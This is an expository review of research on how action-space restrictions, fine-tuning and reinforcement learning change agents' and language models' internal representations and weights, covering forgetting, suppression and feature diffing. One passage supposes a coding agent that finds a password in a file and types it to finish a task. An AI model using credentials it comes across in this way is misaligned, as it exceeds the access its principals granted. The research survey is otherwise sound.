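*Environmental drivers of systematicity and generalisation in a situated agent* (Hill, Lampinen and colleagues, 2019) tested what helps an agent follow new combinations of familiar words, such as an instruction to put a picture frame on a bed when it had only practised lifting the frame. In a flat grid world, agents that saw the whole grid from above succeeded in 40% of new cases. Agents that saw a smaller window centred on themselves succeeded in 60%, close to the 63% achieved by agents in a three-dimensional room. Both grid-world versions had the same actions, so comparing them isolates the effect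 of observations.

Hill and colleagues also compared an agent that could move around with a classifier that saw one still image. The two networks were identical except for their final layers. On new combinations of colour and shape, the agent scored 100% and the classifier 80%. But the agent saw many more views and learned by RL, while the classifier learned from labelled examples. Hill and colleagues credit the variety of views, and the experiment can't show that having more actions helped in any other way.

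No study seems to have removed useful actions while holding observations fixed and then compared what the agents represent. *A General Approach of Automated Environment Design* (2025) reviews several experiments that changed action spaces in games and robotics, but it reports only effects on learning speed, performance and robustness. *Minimal Embodiment Enables Efficient Learning of Number Concepts in Robot* (2026) kept a robot's images fixed and shuffled the joint positions that the robot learned to predict alongside counting. The shuffling did not affect counting, but it changed the robot's motor information rather than its set of actions.

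*Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest comparison. In Craftax, a game with 43 actions, "descend" works only on a staircase. Some agents could always choose any action, while others had a mask that removed each action wherever it would be useless or dangerous. The team measured how similar an agent's activations were between states where "descend" worked and states where it didn't. The correlation was about 0.8 to 1.0 for masked agents and fell to about 0.3 for unmasked ones.

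In one version of the experiment, masked agents scored 45.6 with the mask and −0.9 without it. They had never needed to learn when an action was possible, because the mask removed impossible actions. When the team also trained masked agents to predict which actions were possible, the correlation fell to about 0.4, and these agents scored 43.2 using their own predictions in place of the mask. Their available actions hadn't changed, so the difference came from the extra training signal.

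The masks left nearly every useful action available, so this was a much milder restriction than losing an ability. A high correlation also doesn't prove that information is missing, since a probe might still find it. The two groups also had different experiences, because unmasked agents became so unlikely to try "descend" that they rarely reached the deeper floors for over 100 million frames.

### Fewer actions also mean less data

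Almost every comparison of action spaces is hard to interpret because the agents also differ in what they have experienced. In *Boosting Reinforcement Learning in 3D Visuospatial Tasks Through Human-Informed Curriculum Design* (2025), an agent had to judge whether two objects were the same. It had more than 500 million possible states when it could move freely, but only 12 to 192 when it chose among fixed viewpoints. If the restricted agent failed to represent the back of an object, the cause might be the missing actions or the fact that the agent had never seen the back.

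In 1963, the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein linked two young animals so that both saw the same things but only one controlled the movement. Only that animal developed normal visual skills. Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built a version of this experiment with two artificial agents. One played Atari games, and the other trained on exactly the same data in the same order.

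The passive agent usually played much worse than the active one. The two agents tended to agree about the value of actions that the active agent commonly took, but agreed less about other actions. Letting the passive agent generate 10% to 20% of its own data helped substantially, and letting it generate half closed the gap. The passive agent also did better when the active agent explored more, which suggests that poor coverage of alternative actions caused much of its poor performance.

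Ostrovski and colleagues also copied a trained agent, froze the original, and trained the copy only on the original's play. In all but the easiest games, the copy's performance soon collapsed. An agent can therefore lose a skill it already has when its data cover too few alternatives. Language models trained with RL in sandboxes are less prone to this failure because they learn from their own attempts.

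A similar design could test the effect of the action set itself. Researchers would train two agents with different action sets on the same recordings, then probe both for the same facts. Without such a test, if a restricted agent lacks a representation, missing data is at least as likely to be the cause as the restricted actions.

### The limits of a closed environment

The blind navigators and the Sokoban agent show that an agent with very few actions can model its environment well. The scope of that knowledge depends on what its designers put into the environment. The navigators could find their way through unfamiliar houses because they had trained in copies of many real ones, but their training contained no information about the people who lived in those houses or the computer running the simulation.

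Dean, Alonso and Mondragón (2023) make the same point in *Algebras of actions in an agent's representations of the world*, using a maze with an inaccessible section. If an agent never comes into contact with that section, the section can't affect the agent's representation.

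## Controlled experiments on what fine-tuning does to existing abilities

A pretrained model starts with far more knowledge than an agent trained from scratch, but nobody has a full list of what it knows, so it is hard to measure what it loses in fine-tuning. Some researchers therefore train small models to have specific abilities, fine-tune them on something else, and test which abilities remain.

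### From counting a's to counting b's

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2024) studied fine-tuning in two ways in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*. They used Tracr, a tool that turns a short program directly into the weights of a transformer, the kind of network used in language models. Because the weights came from a program that counted the a's in a string, they knew exactly how the network did the counting. They also trained a transformer with about three million parameters on strings of a's, b's and c's from an artificial grammar. It learned five kinds of task, including counting a given letter.

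They then fine-tuned both models to count b's. Some of the training data contained a shortcut. In the grammar experiments, for example, there was exactly one more b than a, so a model could get the right answer by counting the a's and adding one. They also varied the share of pretraining tasks about b, from 0.1% to 30%.

When b had been rare and every fine-tuning example contained the shortcut, the ability to count a's seemed to vanish. In one run, the grammar model's accuracy on a's fell from 100% to 0.4% after 1,000 steps. It scored 99.9% on b's when the shortcut worked and 0% when it didn't, so it had not learned to count b's.

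### The wrapper

Linear probes on the fine-tuned models could usually still recover the number of a's about as well as before. Jain and colleagues also identified and removed the neurons that most hindered counting a's. In models fine-tuned at low learning rates (the learning rate sets how far each step moves the weights), removing just 5 to 15 neurons restored the old ability, while accuracy on b's fell. In the Tracr model, removing a single weight raised accuracy on a's by more than 60%, provided the fine-tuning data contained the shortcut.

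Jain and colleagues call such a small addition a wrapper. If f(x) is the number of a's in string x, the fine-tuned model computes

g(f(x)), where g(n) = n + 1

The model still runs the old calculation and only changes its result before the output, so this is disconnected knowledge. The team used examples of counting a's to choose which neurons to remove, so the removal could in principle have created some of the ability. But it is hard to see how deleting one weight could create a mechanism for counting.

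In another experiment, the model learned three markers that all meant "count", and the team used only one of them in fine-tuning. Afterward, the model could no longer count a's with that marker, but it still counted them perfectly with the other two, as long as b had been common enough in pretraining.

### Bringing the skill back

The team then retrained the models on counting a's. When b had been common in pretraining, the skill returned within 100 to 1,000 steps. When b had been rare, it took about 3,000. A comparison model that had learned to count b's first and then a's needed 4,500 steps and a higher learning rate. The paper's abstract describes revival after "only a few gradient steps", which understates even the fastest cases. The slowest case took only about a third fewer steps than the comparison model, so the probes and the pruning are better evidence there that the skill had survived.

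Jain and colleagues repeated the test with a 91-million-parameter model that wrote children's stories and could include a plot twist on request. They fine-tuned it to stop including twists. Their harshest method removed all stories with twists from the fine-tuning data and added requests for twists to prompts whose stories had none. With the higher of two learning rates, only 12% of the model's stories then had a twist, the same as for a comparison model that had never seen one in pretraining. After 30 steps of retraining, 56% of the fine-tuned model's stories had a twist, compared with 31% of the comparison model's. By 3,000 steps the comparison model had caught up on this measure, though it still predicted the text of stories with twists less well.

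Nearly all of these percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, so each may come from only 16 stories. The probe results are probably more reliable. Fine-tuning removed only a little information about twists, and the probes detected untargeted features, such as bad endings, almost as well as before.

### When the old ability suffered

The damage depended on the learning rate, the length of training and how relevant the old skill was to the new task. The table gives the grammar model's accuracy at counting a's after fine-tuning on b's without the shortcut. Before fine-tuning, accuracy was about 100% in every case.

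| Learning rate | b rare in pretraining, 1,000 steps | b rare, 10,000 steps | b common in pretraining, 1,000 steps | b common, 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 9.7% | 9.5% | 98.9% | 14.7% |
| 0.00001 | 48.9% | 10.2% | 100% | 97.5% |
| 0.000001 | 100% | 29.0% | 100% | 99.9% |

These figures measure behaviour, so a low score doesn't prove that the skill was erased. At the highest learning rate, the probes also did worse, especially when b had been rare, but retraining still restored the skill. The Tracr model showed the clearest real damage. Retraining restored its old skill after fine-tuning at a learning rate of 0.01, but not after fine-tuning at 0.1, when its attention had shifted away from the a's. Tracr models are compiled from programs and have unusual weights, so these thresholds probably don't carry over to ordinary models.

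Later work suggests that the wrapper account best describes the early part of fine-tuning. Luo and colleagues, whose English and French experiment showed forgetting in two stages, also fine-tuned models on an artificial grammar after deleting some of its rules. They then restored the rules and measured how quickly the models relearned them. During the first stage, models relearned higher-level rules much faster than an untrained network learned them. After the second, slower stage, they had lost this advantage.

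For the lowest-level rules, however, a fine-tuned network always took longer than an untrained one, which learned them in very few steps. The fine-tuned network first had to unlearn its tendency to avoid them. Slow relearning can therefore be a sign of strong suppression as well as of erasure.

Palit and colleagues restored old facts by subtracting a single direction from each weight change. In a simplified model, they found a similar limit to this repair. It recovered less and less as fine-tuning continued, and it barely helped with old facts that had the same answers as new facts. Overlap between old and new material can therefore do harm, whereas in the counting experiments earlier practice with b protected the old skill.

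### Later tests in language models

*Representational Inertia* (2026) reports a more direct test of whether a fine-tuned model's original computations still work. The experiment copied activations at one layer of the model from before fine-tuning into the fine-tuned model, then ran the fine-tuned model's remaining layers on them. The patched model behaved like the original. For example, a model fine-tuned on bad medical advice gave safe advice again. The later layers had evidently kept their ability to process the old activations. But because those activations came from the original model, the test can't show whether the fine-tuned model's earlier layers could still produce them.

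In *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026), models trained on repeated mathematics solutions fell below the base model in mathematics after a later training stage with no mathematics practice. Their skill returned after training on answer format alone, which suggests that most of it had been suppressed.

*The Surprising Effectiveness of Deleting Weights in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a method that improves a model only by setting selected weights to zero. Deleting about 0.04% of the model's weights raised scores on new tasks by up to 53.2 percentage points, while accuracy on earlier tasks stayed within one point of the base model's. Much of what fine-tuning seems to add may therefore already be present in the base model but suppressed by something else in the network.

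Still, losses in real models are common. *Spectral Unforgetting* (2026) reports a collapse on at least one benchmark in 13 of 14 combinations of model and fine-tuning task. In one, medical training raised a four-billion-parameter model's medical scores but drastically reduced its accuracy in mathematics. The paper's repair method needs no new training data but uses the original model's weights, so a successful repair doesn't show that the damaged model still contained the ability.

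### One task, two starting points

Lin (2024), in *Fine-tuned network relies on generic representation to solve unseen cognitive task*, studied how a model solves a new task from neuroscience in which the only correct responses are "Choose left" and "Choose right". Each prompt gave numbers for the strength of leftward and rightward motion and for the amounts of green and red, along with a cue for which pair to compare. If the cue was motion and the numbers were 0.4 for left and 0.6 for right, the correct response was "Choose right", whatever the colours.

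Lin fine-tuned GPT-2, a 117-million-parameter language model from 2019, and also trained the same network from scratch, starting with random weights. The model trained from scratch needed ten times as many examples to do equally well. Lin then switched off the attention heads, which move information between words, one at a time. The fine-tuned model's performance dropped most when Lin removed certain later-layer heads whose attention patterns looked like general language processing. In the model trained from scratch, only heads in the first layer mattered much, and these focused on the numbers.

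Both networks had the same task and allowed responses, so the difference must come from their starting points. Restricting the output did not cause the pretrained model to replace its general mechanisms with a specialised solution. But Lin inferred that the later heads came from pretraining partly because they looked different in the other model. Lin studied a single task, relied largely on visual comparisons, and did not report whether the fine-tuned GPT-2 could still write ordinary English.

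### Three, six or nine actions

Carta, Romac and colleagues (2023) ran the most literal test of action-space size, reported in *Grounding Large Language Models in Interactive Environments with Online Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Flan-T5, a pretrained language model with 780 million parameters, to move around a room described to it only in text. At each step the model assigned a probability to the wording of every allowed action, and the program rescaled these probabilities to sum to one. RL then adjusted all of the model's weights.

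For the task of going to a named object, one version allowed only "turn left", "turn right" and "go forward". A second added "pick up", "drop" and "toggle", which were useless for this task. A third also added "sleep", "do nothing" and "think". The team averaged the success rate over all of training, so an agent that learned faster scored higher.

The number of actions did not affect the pretrained agent's performance. The other agents, which had no language pretraining or reused only Flan-T5's word embeddings, did worse as the number rose. Carta and colleagues suggest that the pretrained model's existing knowledge helped it quickly discard useless actions.

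This experiment measured behaviour, not representations. The three agents could have represented the room quite differently while learning equally fast. All the actions that varied were useless, so the result can't show what happens when a model loses an action it needs. Each result averages only two training runs.

Other tests in the paper did show that training had left the agent with narrow behaviour. After training on several tasks, it coped well with unfamiliar object names, but its success rate fell by 87%, to 0.12, when synonyms such as "move ahead" replaced the names of actions. The original Flan-T5's success rate with those synonyms was only 0.01, so training had still helped. When the team translated the simple navigation task into French, the trained agent succeeded 2% of the time, compared with 30% for random choices. Flan-T5 can translate simple sentences, so the agent may have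 failed to connect its new skill to the French it knew, but it may also have lost its French during training, and the experiment doesn't show which happened.

### When fine-tuning reuses features and when it learns new ones

A network can solve a new task by recombining its existing features, which researchers call lazy learning, or by changing the features themselves, which they call rich learning. The scale of the weights partly determines which occurs. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) explains that scaling up a network's output tends to make learning lazy, while scaling it down makes learning richer. When the weights are large, tiny relative changes are enough to fit the new data, so the features hardly change.

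Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, worked out the consequences for a very simple network. Each feature d has a first-layer weight w and an output weight v, and its strength is their product, β = w · v. (A second set of weights allows negative strengths.) After pretraining, the output weights go back to a fixed value and fine-tuning begins. When there are fewer examples than features, many combinations of strengths fit the data equally well. Anguita and colleagues prove that training chooses the combination with the lowest total cost, and that the cost depends on the starting weights. There are three extreme cases:

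| Cost of giving a feature strength β | Effect on fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| β² / (the feature's strength after pretraining) | Reuses pretrained features with little change |
| Size of β | Picks a few features, whether or not pretraining used them |
| β² | Spreads the work over many features and ignores pretraining |

Suppose two features would fit the new data equally well, but after pretraining one has a strength of 1 and the other, nearly unused, has a strength of 0.01. In the first case, the penalty for giving a feature a strength of 1 is 1 for the stronger feature and 100 for the weaker one, so the network will reuse the stronger feature. In the other two cases, the penalty is the same for both features.

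The balance between the layers before pretraining plays a large part in which case applies. The theory measures it as

λ = (w² − v²) / (w² + v²)

When λ is close to 1, the first layer starts with much larger weights, and fine-tuning tends to reuse its features. Fine-tuning can learn new features when λ is close to −1, because the first layer's weights start small. Values in between allow some of both, so the network still relies on old features but concentrates on the few it needs. A network provably can't get the full benefit of both at once. Large initial weights overall, or large output weights at the start of fine-tuning, lead to the third case, where pretraining doesn't help.

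Anguita and colleagues tested these ideas by pretraining an image classifier on 98 image classes and fine-tuning it on two others. Networks with smaller initial weights in the early layers generally learned the new classes better, although the settings did not always rank in the same order. After fine-tuning, activity in the final layer varied along fewer dimensions, most of which the pretrained network also used.

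The theory is about success on the new task, and its setup resets the old output weights, so it doesn't predict how much of an old ability will survive. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) comes closer by proving that a simple network can learn a missing feature while preserving the useful ones from pretraining.

### Directions set in pretraining

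Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Induces a Reusable Spectral Basis for Downstream Task Adaptation*, looked for the same pattern in the weights of real vision and language models. A layer's weight matrix W can be written as a sum of simple parts:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part detects one direction v in the layer's input and produces a matching direction u in its output, with strength σ. The team compared the strongest directions before and after fine-tuning and found that they had barely turned, especially in the early layers. In most cases this was because the updates were small. Where a large update left these directions nearly unchanged, it pointed along directions that were already strong and so reinforced them.

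Restoring the original directions in a fine-tuned language model barely changed its scores, but substituting random directions greatly lowered them. Fine-tuning on randomly shuffled labels changed the directions substantially, so their stability depends on whether the pretrained features suit the task.

*Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) likewise reports that ordinary fine-tuning changes representations most clearly in the deepest layer. This fits with Jain and colleagues' finding that the wrappers were often in the second half of the network.

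Stable leading directions are encouraging but do not guarantee that a model has kept everything it knew. Yu and colleagues removed up to 90% of the weakest directions with negligible effect on the tasks they tested. But a rarely needed fact might depend on one of those weaker directions, which turn more during fine-tuning. Scores on a few common tasks would not reveal its loss.

### What toy models leave open

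Researchers can prove that an old ability survived in a toy model because they designed the model and know what to look for. They can't tell from this how often abilities survive in a large model, where thousands of them may share weights. More capacity might reduce interference, but longer training could increase it. In the counting experiments, the outcome depended on the learning rate, the number of steps and earlier practice with the new task. Nobody knows how the earlier practice in those experiments compares with that of a coding model whose knowledge of medicine is in question.

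Apart from Carta and colleagues' study, these experiments mostly used supervised training. RL may need a smaller wrapper than supervised training does, or none, because it builds on answers the model already gives. None of the experiments removed an action the model needed and then looked for the effects inside the network.

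## What reinforcement learning changes in a language model's weights

After RL, most of a language model's weights often have the same stored values as before. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared ten openly available models before and after training, covering seven algorithms. A weight counted as unchanged if its value moved by no more than 0.00001. RL left 68.5% to 96% of each model's weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged.

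Two of the models learned from a fixed collection of rated answers, and only 4% to 5% of their weights changed. Four others learned from their own fresh attempts, as a coding model in a sandbox does, and 14% to 31.5% of their weights changed. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which trained for more than 8,000 steps, had the smallest change of these four, at 14%.

Separate training runs updated the same weights more often than chance would predict. When two runs differed only in their random seed, about 60% of the weights updated in one run were also updated in the other, compared with 37% expected by chance. When the seed, data and algorithm all differed, one run shared 59% of its updated weights with the other, compared with 23% expected by chance. Mukherjee and colleagues also repeated two training runs, freezing every weight that the original run had not updated. The resulting models scored at least as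 well as the originals, and every weight ended within 0.0001 of its final value in the original run.

The share of weights that training changes seems to depend most on how closely the training text resembles what the model already writes. SFT on one model's own correct answers left about 91% of its weights unchanged, while a preference-training method applied to unfamiliar answers left only about 7% unchanged. The KL penalty that many RL recipes include made almost no difference (69.8% unchanged with it and 68.8% without).

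### Changes too small to store

Most of these models store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with only two or three significant digits. The gap between neighbouring values grows with the size of the weight, from about 0.000008 for a weight of 0.001 to about 0.00012 for a weight of 0.02. A fixed cutoff of 0.00001 therefore misses the smallest possible changes to small weights.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, instead counted every change in a stored value. In the models they tested, RL left 36% to 92% of weights unchanged and SFT left 0.6% to 18.8%. RL still changed fewer weights than SFT, but in some models it changed most of them. The stricter count may not be the only reason these figures are lower than the earlier ones, because the models also differ.

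Rounding also hides changes. In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) found that at each step of RL, about 99% of weights receive a non-zero gradient, yet about 99% of the stored values stay the same. A weight of 0.02 has to move by roughly 0.02/256, or 0.00008, before its stored value changes. At a typical RL learning rate, one step moves it by about 0.000003, so the change would take about 26 steps in the same direction. Training software usually keeps a more precise copy of the weights, where these small movements add up.

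Mukherjee and colleagues concluded from one model that about 70% of its weights were untouched throughout training. It now seems more likely that many of them moved by amounts too small to register. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) repeated their RL training in a 32-bit format, and the sparsity of the weight changes disappeared while performance stayed identical. Zhu and colleagues removed most of the sparsity by raising the learning rate. RL usually has a lower learning rate than SFT, which probably explains part of the difference between the two methods.

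### The three gates

Zhu and colleagues argue that rounding can't be the whole explanation. Because the precise copy accumulates small movements, a weight that RL kept pushing in one direction would eventually show a change. Five RL runs from the same base model, with different data and algorithms, also tended to change the same weights. In one layer, about 58% of the weights changed in either of two runs were changed in both, compared with about 43% by chance. Their explanation has three parts, which they call gates.

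The first gate limits the size of each step. RL reweights answers the model already gives, so a single update shifts its outputs only slightly. If the KL divergence between the model's outputs before and after the step is at most K, then the size of the weight change is at most about

√(2K / μ)

where μ is the lowest sensitivity of the outputs to any of the weight changes under consideration. Cutting K to a quarter halves the limit. Zhu and colleagues show that a similar limit applies even without an explicit KL penalty, because common RL algorithms cap how much each update can gain from changing an answer's probability.

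The second gate concerns where the step goes. The principal directions of a weight matrix are those of the strongest parts in the sum from the previous section, where σₖ is the strength of the k-th strongest part. If a step changes the matrix by ΔW, the space spanned by the k strongest directions can turn by at most an angle θ, where

sin θ ≤ ‖ΔW‖ / (σₖ − σₖ₊₁)

If the gap between the strengths is 2 and the change has size 0.1, the turn is less than three degrees. Zhu and colleagues argue that the structure that pretraining creates therefore steers updates away from the principal directions. The third gate is rounding, which hides the smallest changes and makes the pattern look sparser than it is.

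The first two limits apply to one step at a time, and thousands of small steps can add up to a large change. The second also holds for any small update, including one from SFT, so it doesn't prove that RL tends to change the weights in other directions. The measurements are more persuasive. RL turned the principal directions only slightly and left their strengths nearly unchanged, while SFT turned them much further, even in a comparison where both methods reached similar mathematics scores.

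Zhu and colleagues also identified "principal weights", the entries that are largest when only the strongest parts of a matrix remain. RL changed the stored values of these weights less often than chance would predict. Rounding may again explain some of this, since a large weight has to move further before its stored value changes. A training experiment avoids that problem by limiting which weights RL could change. The model learned worse when only the top half of the principal weights could change than under any other selection they tried. Training closely followed ordinary RL when it could change only weights that were small or not principal, about 70% of the total.

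In another test, they rotated the weights in certain layers without changing what the model computed. The overlap with an ordinary run fell to chance in those layers and stayed high elsewhere. They take this as strong evidence that pretrained structure steers the updates. But rotation also changes what each position in the matrix does, so the overlap would probably have fallen anyway.

The measurements most relevant to restricted action spaces come from six models trained with RL as agents, for tasks such as searching the web, shopping on a simulated website and repairing software. Their principal directions also turned only slightly. None of these models had a counterpart trained with more actions, so the measurements can't isolate the effect of the restriction. Yu and colleagues also found this stability after ordinary fine-tuning, mostly where the updates were small, so it isn't unique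 to RL.

### Random subsets of weights

Even if RL changes similar weights in every run, those weights may not be specially suited to the job. In *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026) let RL change only a random 1% of a model's weights. They tried 20 random selections on models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. Nearly all matched or beat RL on all the weights at mathematics problems or sorting names, although any two selections had almost no weights in common. Performance fell sharply when RL could change only about 0.01% of the weights.

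Only a few combinations of weight changes seem to affect the outputs much. On a sorting task, the gradients of a model with 490 million weights varied mainly along about 44 directions. Adjusting a few million randomly chosen weights can produce a change along nearly any of those directions.

The number of weights that RL changes is a poor measure of how much a model's behaviour has changed. A model trained with RL on only 1% of its weights still learned the same task. The smaller selections of weights needed a learning rate at least 100 times higher, so each weight moved further, and training collapsed more often.

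The choice of weights still matters to some extent. Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026), in *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher*, scored each weight θᵢ by how strongly the model's answers depend on it:

Fᵢ = average of ( ∂ log π(y|x) / ∂θᵢ )²

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x. In a 1.7-billion-parameter model, training only the 0.1% of weights with the highest scores recovered 85% of the gain from full RL, and training the top 5% recovered 99%. Training the same number of randomly selected weights did substantially worse at every size tested. This is hard to reconcile with the other experiment, in which random selections succeeded, unless the models or training settings explain the difference.

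Zhang and colleagues also prove that a weight with a low score has a small average gradient. For a pass-or-fail reward and a success rate of p on every prompt, this average is at most √(p(1 − p)) · √Fᵢ. Many scores are low because a change to one weight often affects all the likely next words in the same way. After "She drank a cup of", for example, a change that favours liquids raises both "tea" and "coffee", so it barely affects the choice between them.

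### How much a reward can teach

Another reason to expect modest changes is that a pass-or-fail reward contains very little information. If the model succeeds with probability p, the result of one attempt carries on average

H(p) = −p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p) bits

A pass-or-fail reward carries at most 1 bit per attempt when the probability of success, p, is one half, and about 0.08 bits when p is 1%. So 100,000 attempts carry at most 100,000 bits, or 12.5 kilobytes, about as much as a few pages of plain text. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) puts the limit for pretraining much higher, at log₂ V bits per token for a vocabulary of V tokens, or about 17 bits if V is 100,000. For similar reasons, Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* recommends small adapters (sets of extra weights added to a frozen model) for RL.

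The one-bit limit applies only to a single pass-or-fail result at the end of an attempt. Researchers quoted in *sft v rl* (2025) point out that rewards for intermediate steps can carry more information, and that a rare success is more informative than a common one. A one-in-a-million success carries about 20 bits, although the average attempt at that success rate carries almost none.

The more serious weakness is that an RL update depends on the attempt as well as its reward. Suppose a coding model finds a password in a file, types it and completes the task. The update makes the model more likely to type that password in similar situations. The count includes the one bit from the reward but leaves out the password, which came from what the model saw and wrote.

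*How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) argues that the limit does not stop RL from storing answers the model already produces often. In its experiment, a small adapter trained on 2,000 prompts stored about 193 bits specific to those examples under SFT and about 57 bits under RL. The model made 48,000 attempts during RL, so the reward could have supplied up to 48,000 bits. The adapter stored far less, which suggests that this ceiling is a poor guide to how much a model will memorise.

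The count is even less useful for judging how much knowledge a model loses in training, because it limits only what the reward can teach. Adding random noise to a model's weights could destroy much of its knowledge without teaching it anything. RL updates contain a lot of noise because they depend on which attempts the model happens to make. *Parameter-Efficient Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that such noise dominated individual updates in one robot experiment.

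### How far the outputs move

Researchers can also measure how much a model has changed by comparing its outputs before and after training. Shenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions or tool use, with many different settings. They measured the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models on prompts from the new task. The divergence predicted fairly well how far scores on unrelated tests fell, with an R² of 0.71 (a perfect fit would be 1). In a small image classifier, where they could run many more experiments, R² was 0.96, compared with only 0.34 to 0.58 for measures of weight change.

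For the same performance on the new task, RL changed the model's outputs less than SFT did, even without a KL penalty. Suppose a model gives correct answer A 40% of the time, correct answer B 10% of the time and wrong answers otherwise. Keeping only its correct attempts gives 80% A and 20% B, a KL divergence of about 0.69 from the original. SFT on examples that always give B also makes every answer correct, but with a divergence of about 2.30. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, RL ends at the policy closest to the original that always succeeds.

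RL causes less forgetting because of the answers the model trains on. In the image experiment, SFT caused even less forgetting than RL when its labels were chosen to be as close as possible to the model's original outputs. The proof uses KL divergence in the opposite direction from the one that best predicted forgetting, though the two directions predicted it almost equally well in the image experiment.

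In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) likewise found that RL moved models less than SFT, but the link with forgetting was weaker, with a correlation of 0.52 across their models, methods and tasks. One Llama model had a KL divergence of 70.6 after RL on arithmetic puzzles and lost nothing on other tasks. A Qwen model had a divergence of only 3.0 after SFT on its own answers to exam questions, yet lost 14 percentage points on other tasks. Divergences from different tasks may not be comparable, so a small value is encouraging but doesn't establish that a model has kept its abilities.

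RL doesn't always make small changes. In a simulation by Chen and colleagues, RL began to cause forgetting as the target behaviour moved further from anything the model did at the start.

### From weights to representations

Even if RL changes few of a model's weights, it can alter the model's representations substantially, because small changes can add up. Suppose a unit in the network multiplies each of 4,096 inputs by a weight and adds the results, and every input equals 1. If 5% of the weights, or 205, each rise by 0.01, the sum rises by 2.05. If each of those weights instead rises or falls by 0.01 at random, the sum typically changes by only about 0.14. The number of changed weights is the same in both cases, so that number alone doesn't determine how much the unit's output changes.

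Mukherjee and colleagues found that RL updated similar proportions of the weights in nearly every layer, and that the changes to each matrix together affected almost every direction it could represent. The weaker parts of an update can also matter. In a robot experiment from *Parameter-Efficient Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Vision-Language-Action Models*, keeping only the 64 strongest directions of the update to each matrix lowered the success rate from 94.1% to 87.0%, as small errors compounded through the layers.

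Large weight changes can also be harmless. The rotations in Zhu and colleagues' experiment altered whole matrices without changing what the model computed. Shenfeld and colleagues found forgetting after some small weight changes and none after some large ones.

The weight evidence therefore makes widespread erasure seem less likely under RL than under SFT, but it can't rule out the loss of particular knowledge. Comparing activations tests this more directly. Shenfeld and colleagues ran random Wikipedia paragraphs through the original and fine-tuned models and compared which paragraphs had similar activations to one another in each model. On a scale where 1 means complete agreement with the original model, RL scored 0.94 and SFT 0.56, although both had reached similar accuracy on the new task. Such a broad measure could stay high even if a model had lost a few facts.

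## What reinforcement learning changes in a language model's internal features

Shenfeld and colleagues compared activations too broadly to show which information RL had changed. Other researchers have broken activations down into features and tracked each one. Their studies restricted the task, training models on mathematics problems with checkable answers. The models had no tools or sandbox but could still write any text, so the results apply only indirectly to a model with few actions.

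### Sparse autoencoders

A single activation rarely has a clear meaning. Networks seem to represent many more features than a layer has activations, so each activation takes part in several features at once. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that tries to separate them. It has a dictionary of features, each with its own direction d. Given the activations a at one layer for one token, it first computes how strongly each feature is present:

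f = ReLU(W·a + b)

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The autoencoder then rebuilds the activations by adding up the directions in proportion to their strengths:

â = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + c

Training adjusts W, b, c and the directions to bring â close to a while keeping most of the strengths at zero. Some versions penalise strong features, and others keep only the k strongest and set the rest to zero. In one experiment described below, the layer had 1,536 activations and the dictionary had 12,288 features, of which only 32 could be active at a time. Because the autoencoder can use so few for each token, many features come to stand for something recognisable, such as a paragraph break. Researchers usually work out what a feature stands for by reading the passages where it is strongest.

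### Crosscoders

If researchers train a separate autoencoder for each of two models, the dictionaries won't match, and feature 2,026 in one may be unrelated to feature 2,026 in the other. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) introduced the crosscoder, which uses a single dictionary for both models. The two models read the same text, and the crosscoder turns their combined activations into one list of feature strengths. It then rebuilds each model's activations separately, so every feature has one direction for the base model and another for the fine-tuned model.

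The normalised relative norm (NRN) compares the sizes of these two directions:

NRN = ‖d_tuned‖ / (‖d_base‖ + ‖d_tuned‖)

If a feature's direction has size 2 in both models, its NRN is 0.5 and the models share it. If the size is 1 in the base model and 4 in the fine-tuned one, the NRN is 0.8. A value near 1 means only the fine-tuned model seems to have the feature, and a value near 0 means only the base model seems to. The score doesn't measure where the directions point or whether either model acts on the feature.

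### The same problems, two training methods

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, fine-tuned two base models, Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B, on the same 47,000 mathematics problems. Under supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the models imitated a larger model's complete, correct solutions. Under reinforcement learning (RL), they wrote their own solutions and were rewarded for correct final answers, with no KL penalty. The team then trained crosscoders on the middle layer of each model, using 400 million tokens of text, half general and half reasoning about mathematics, science and code.

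Most features had an NRN of about 0.5 after either SFT or RL. SFT also produced many features above 0.8, some close to 1, and a smaller group near 0 that the model seemed to have dropped. RL produced very few at either extreme. The pattern was the same in a single crosscoder covering the base, SFT and RL models, and in a repeat with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

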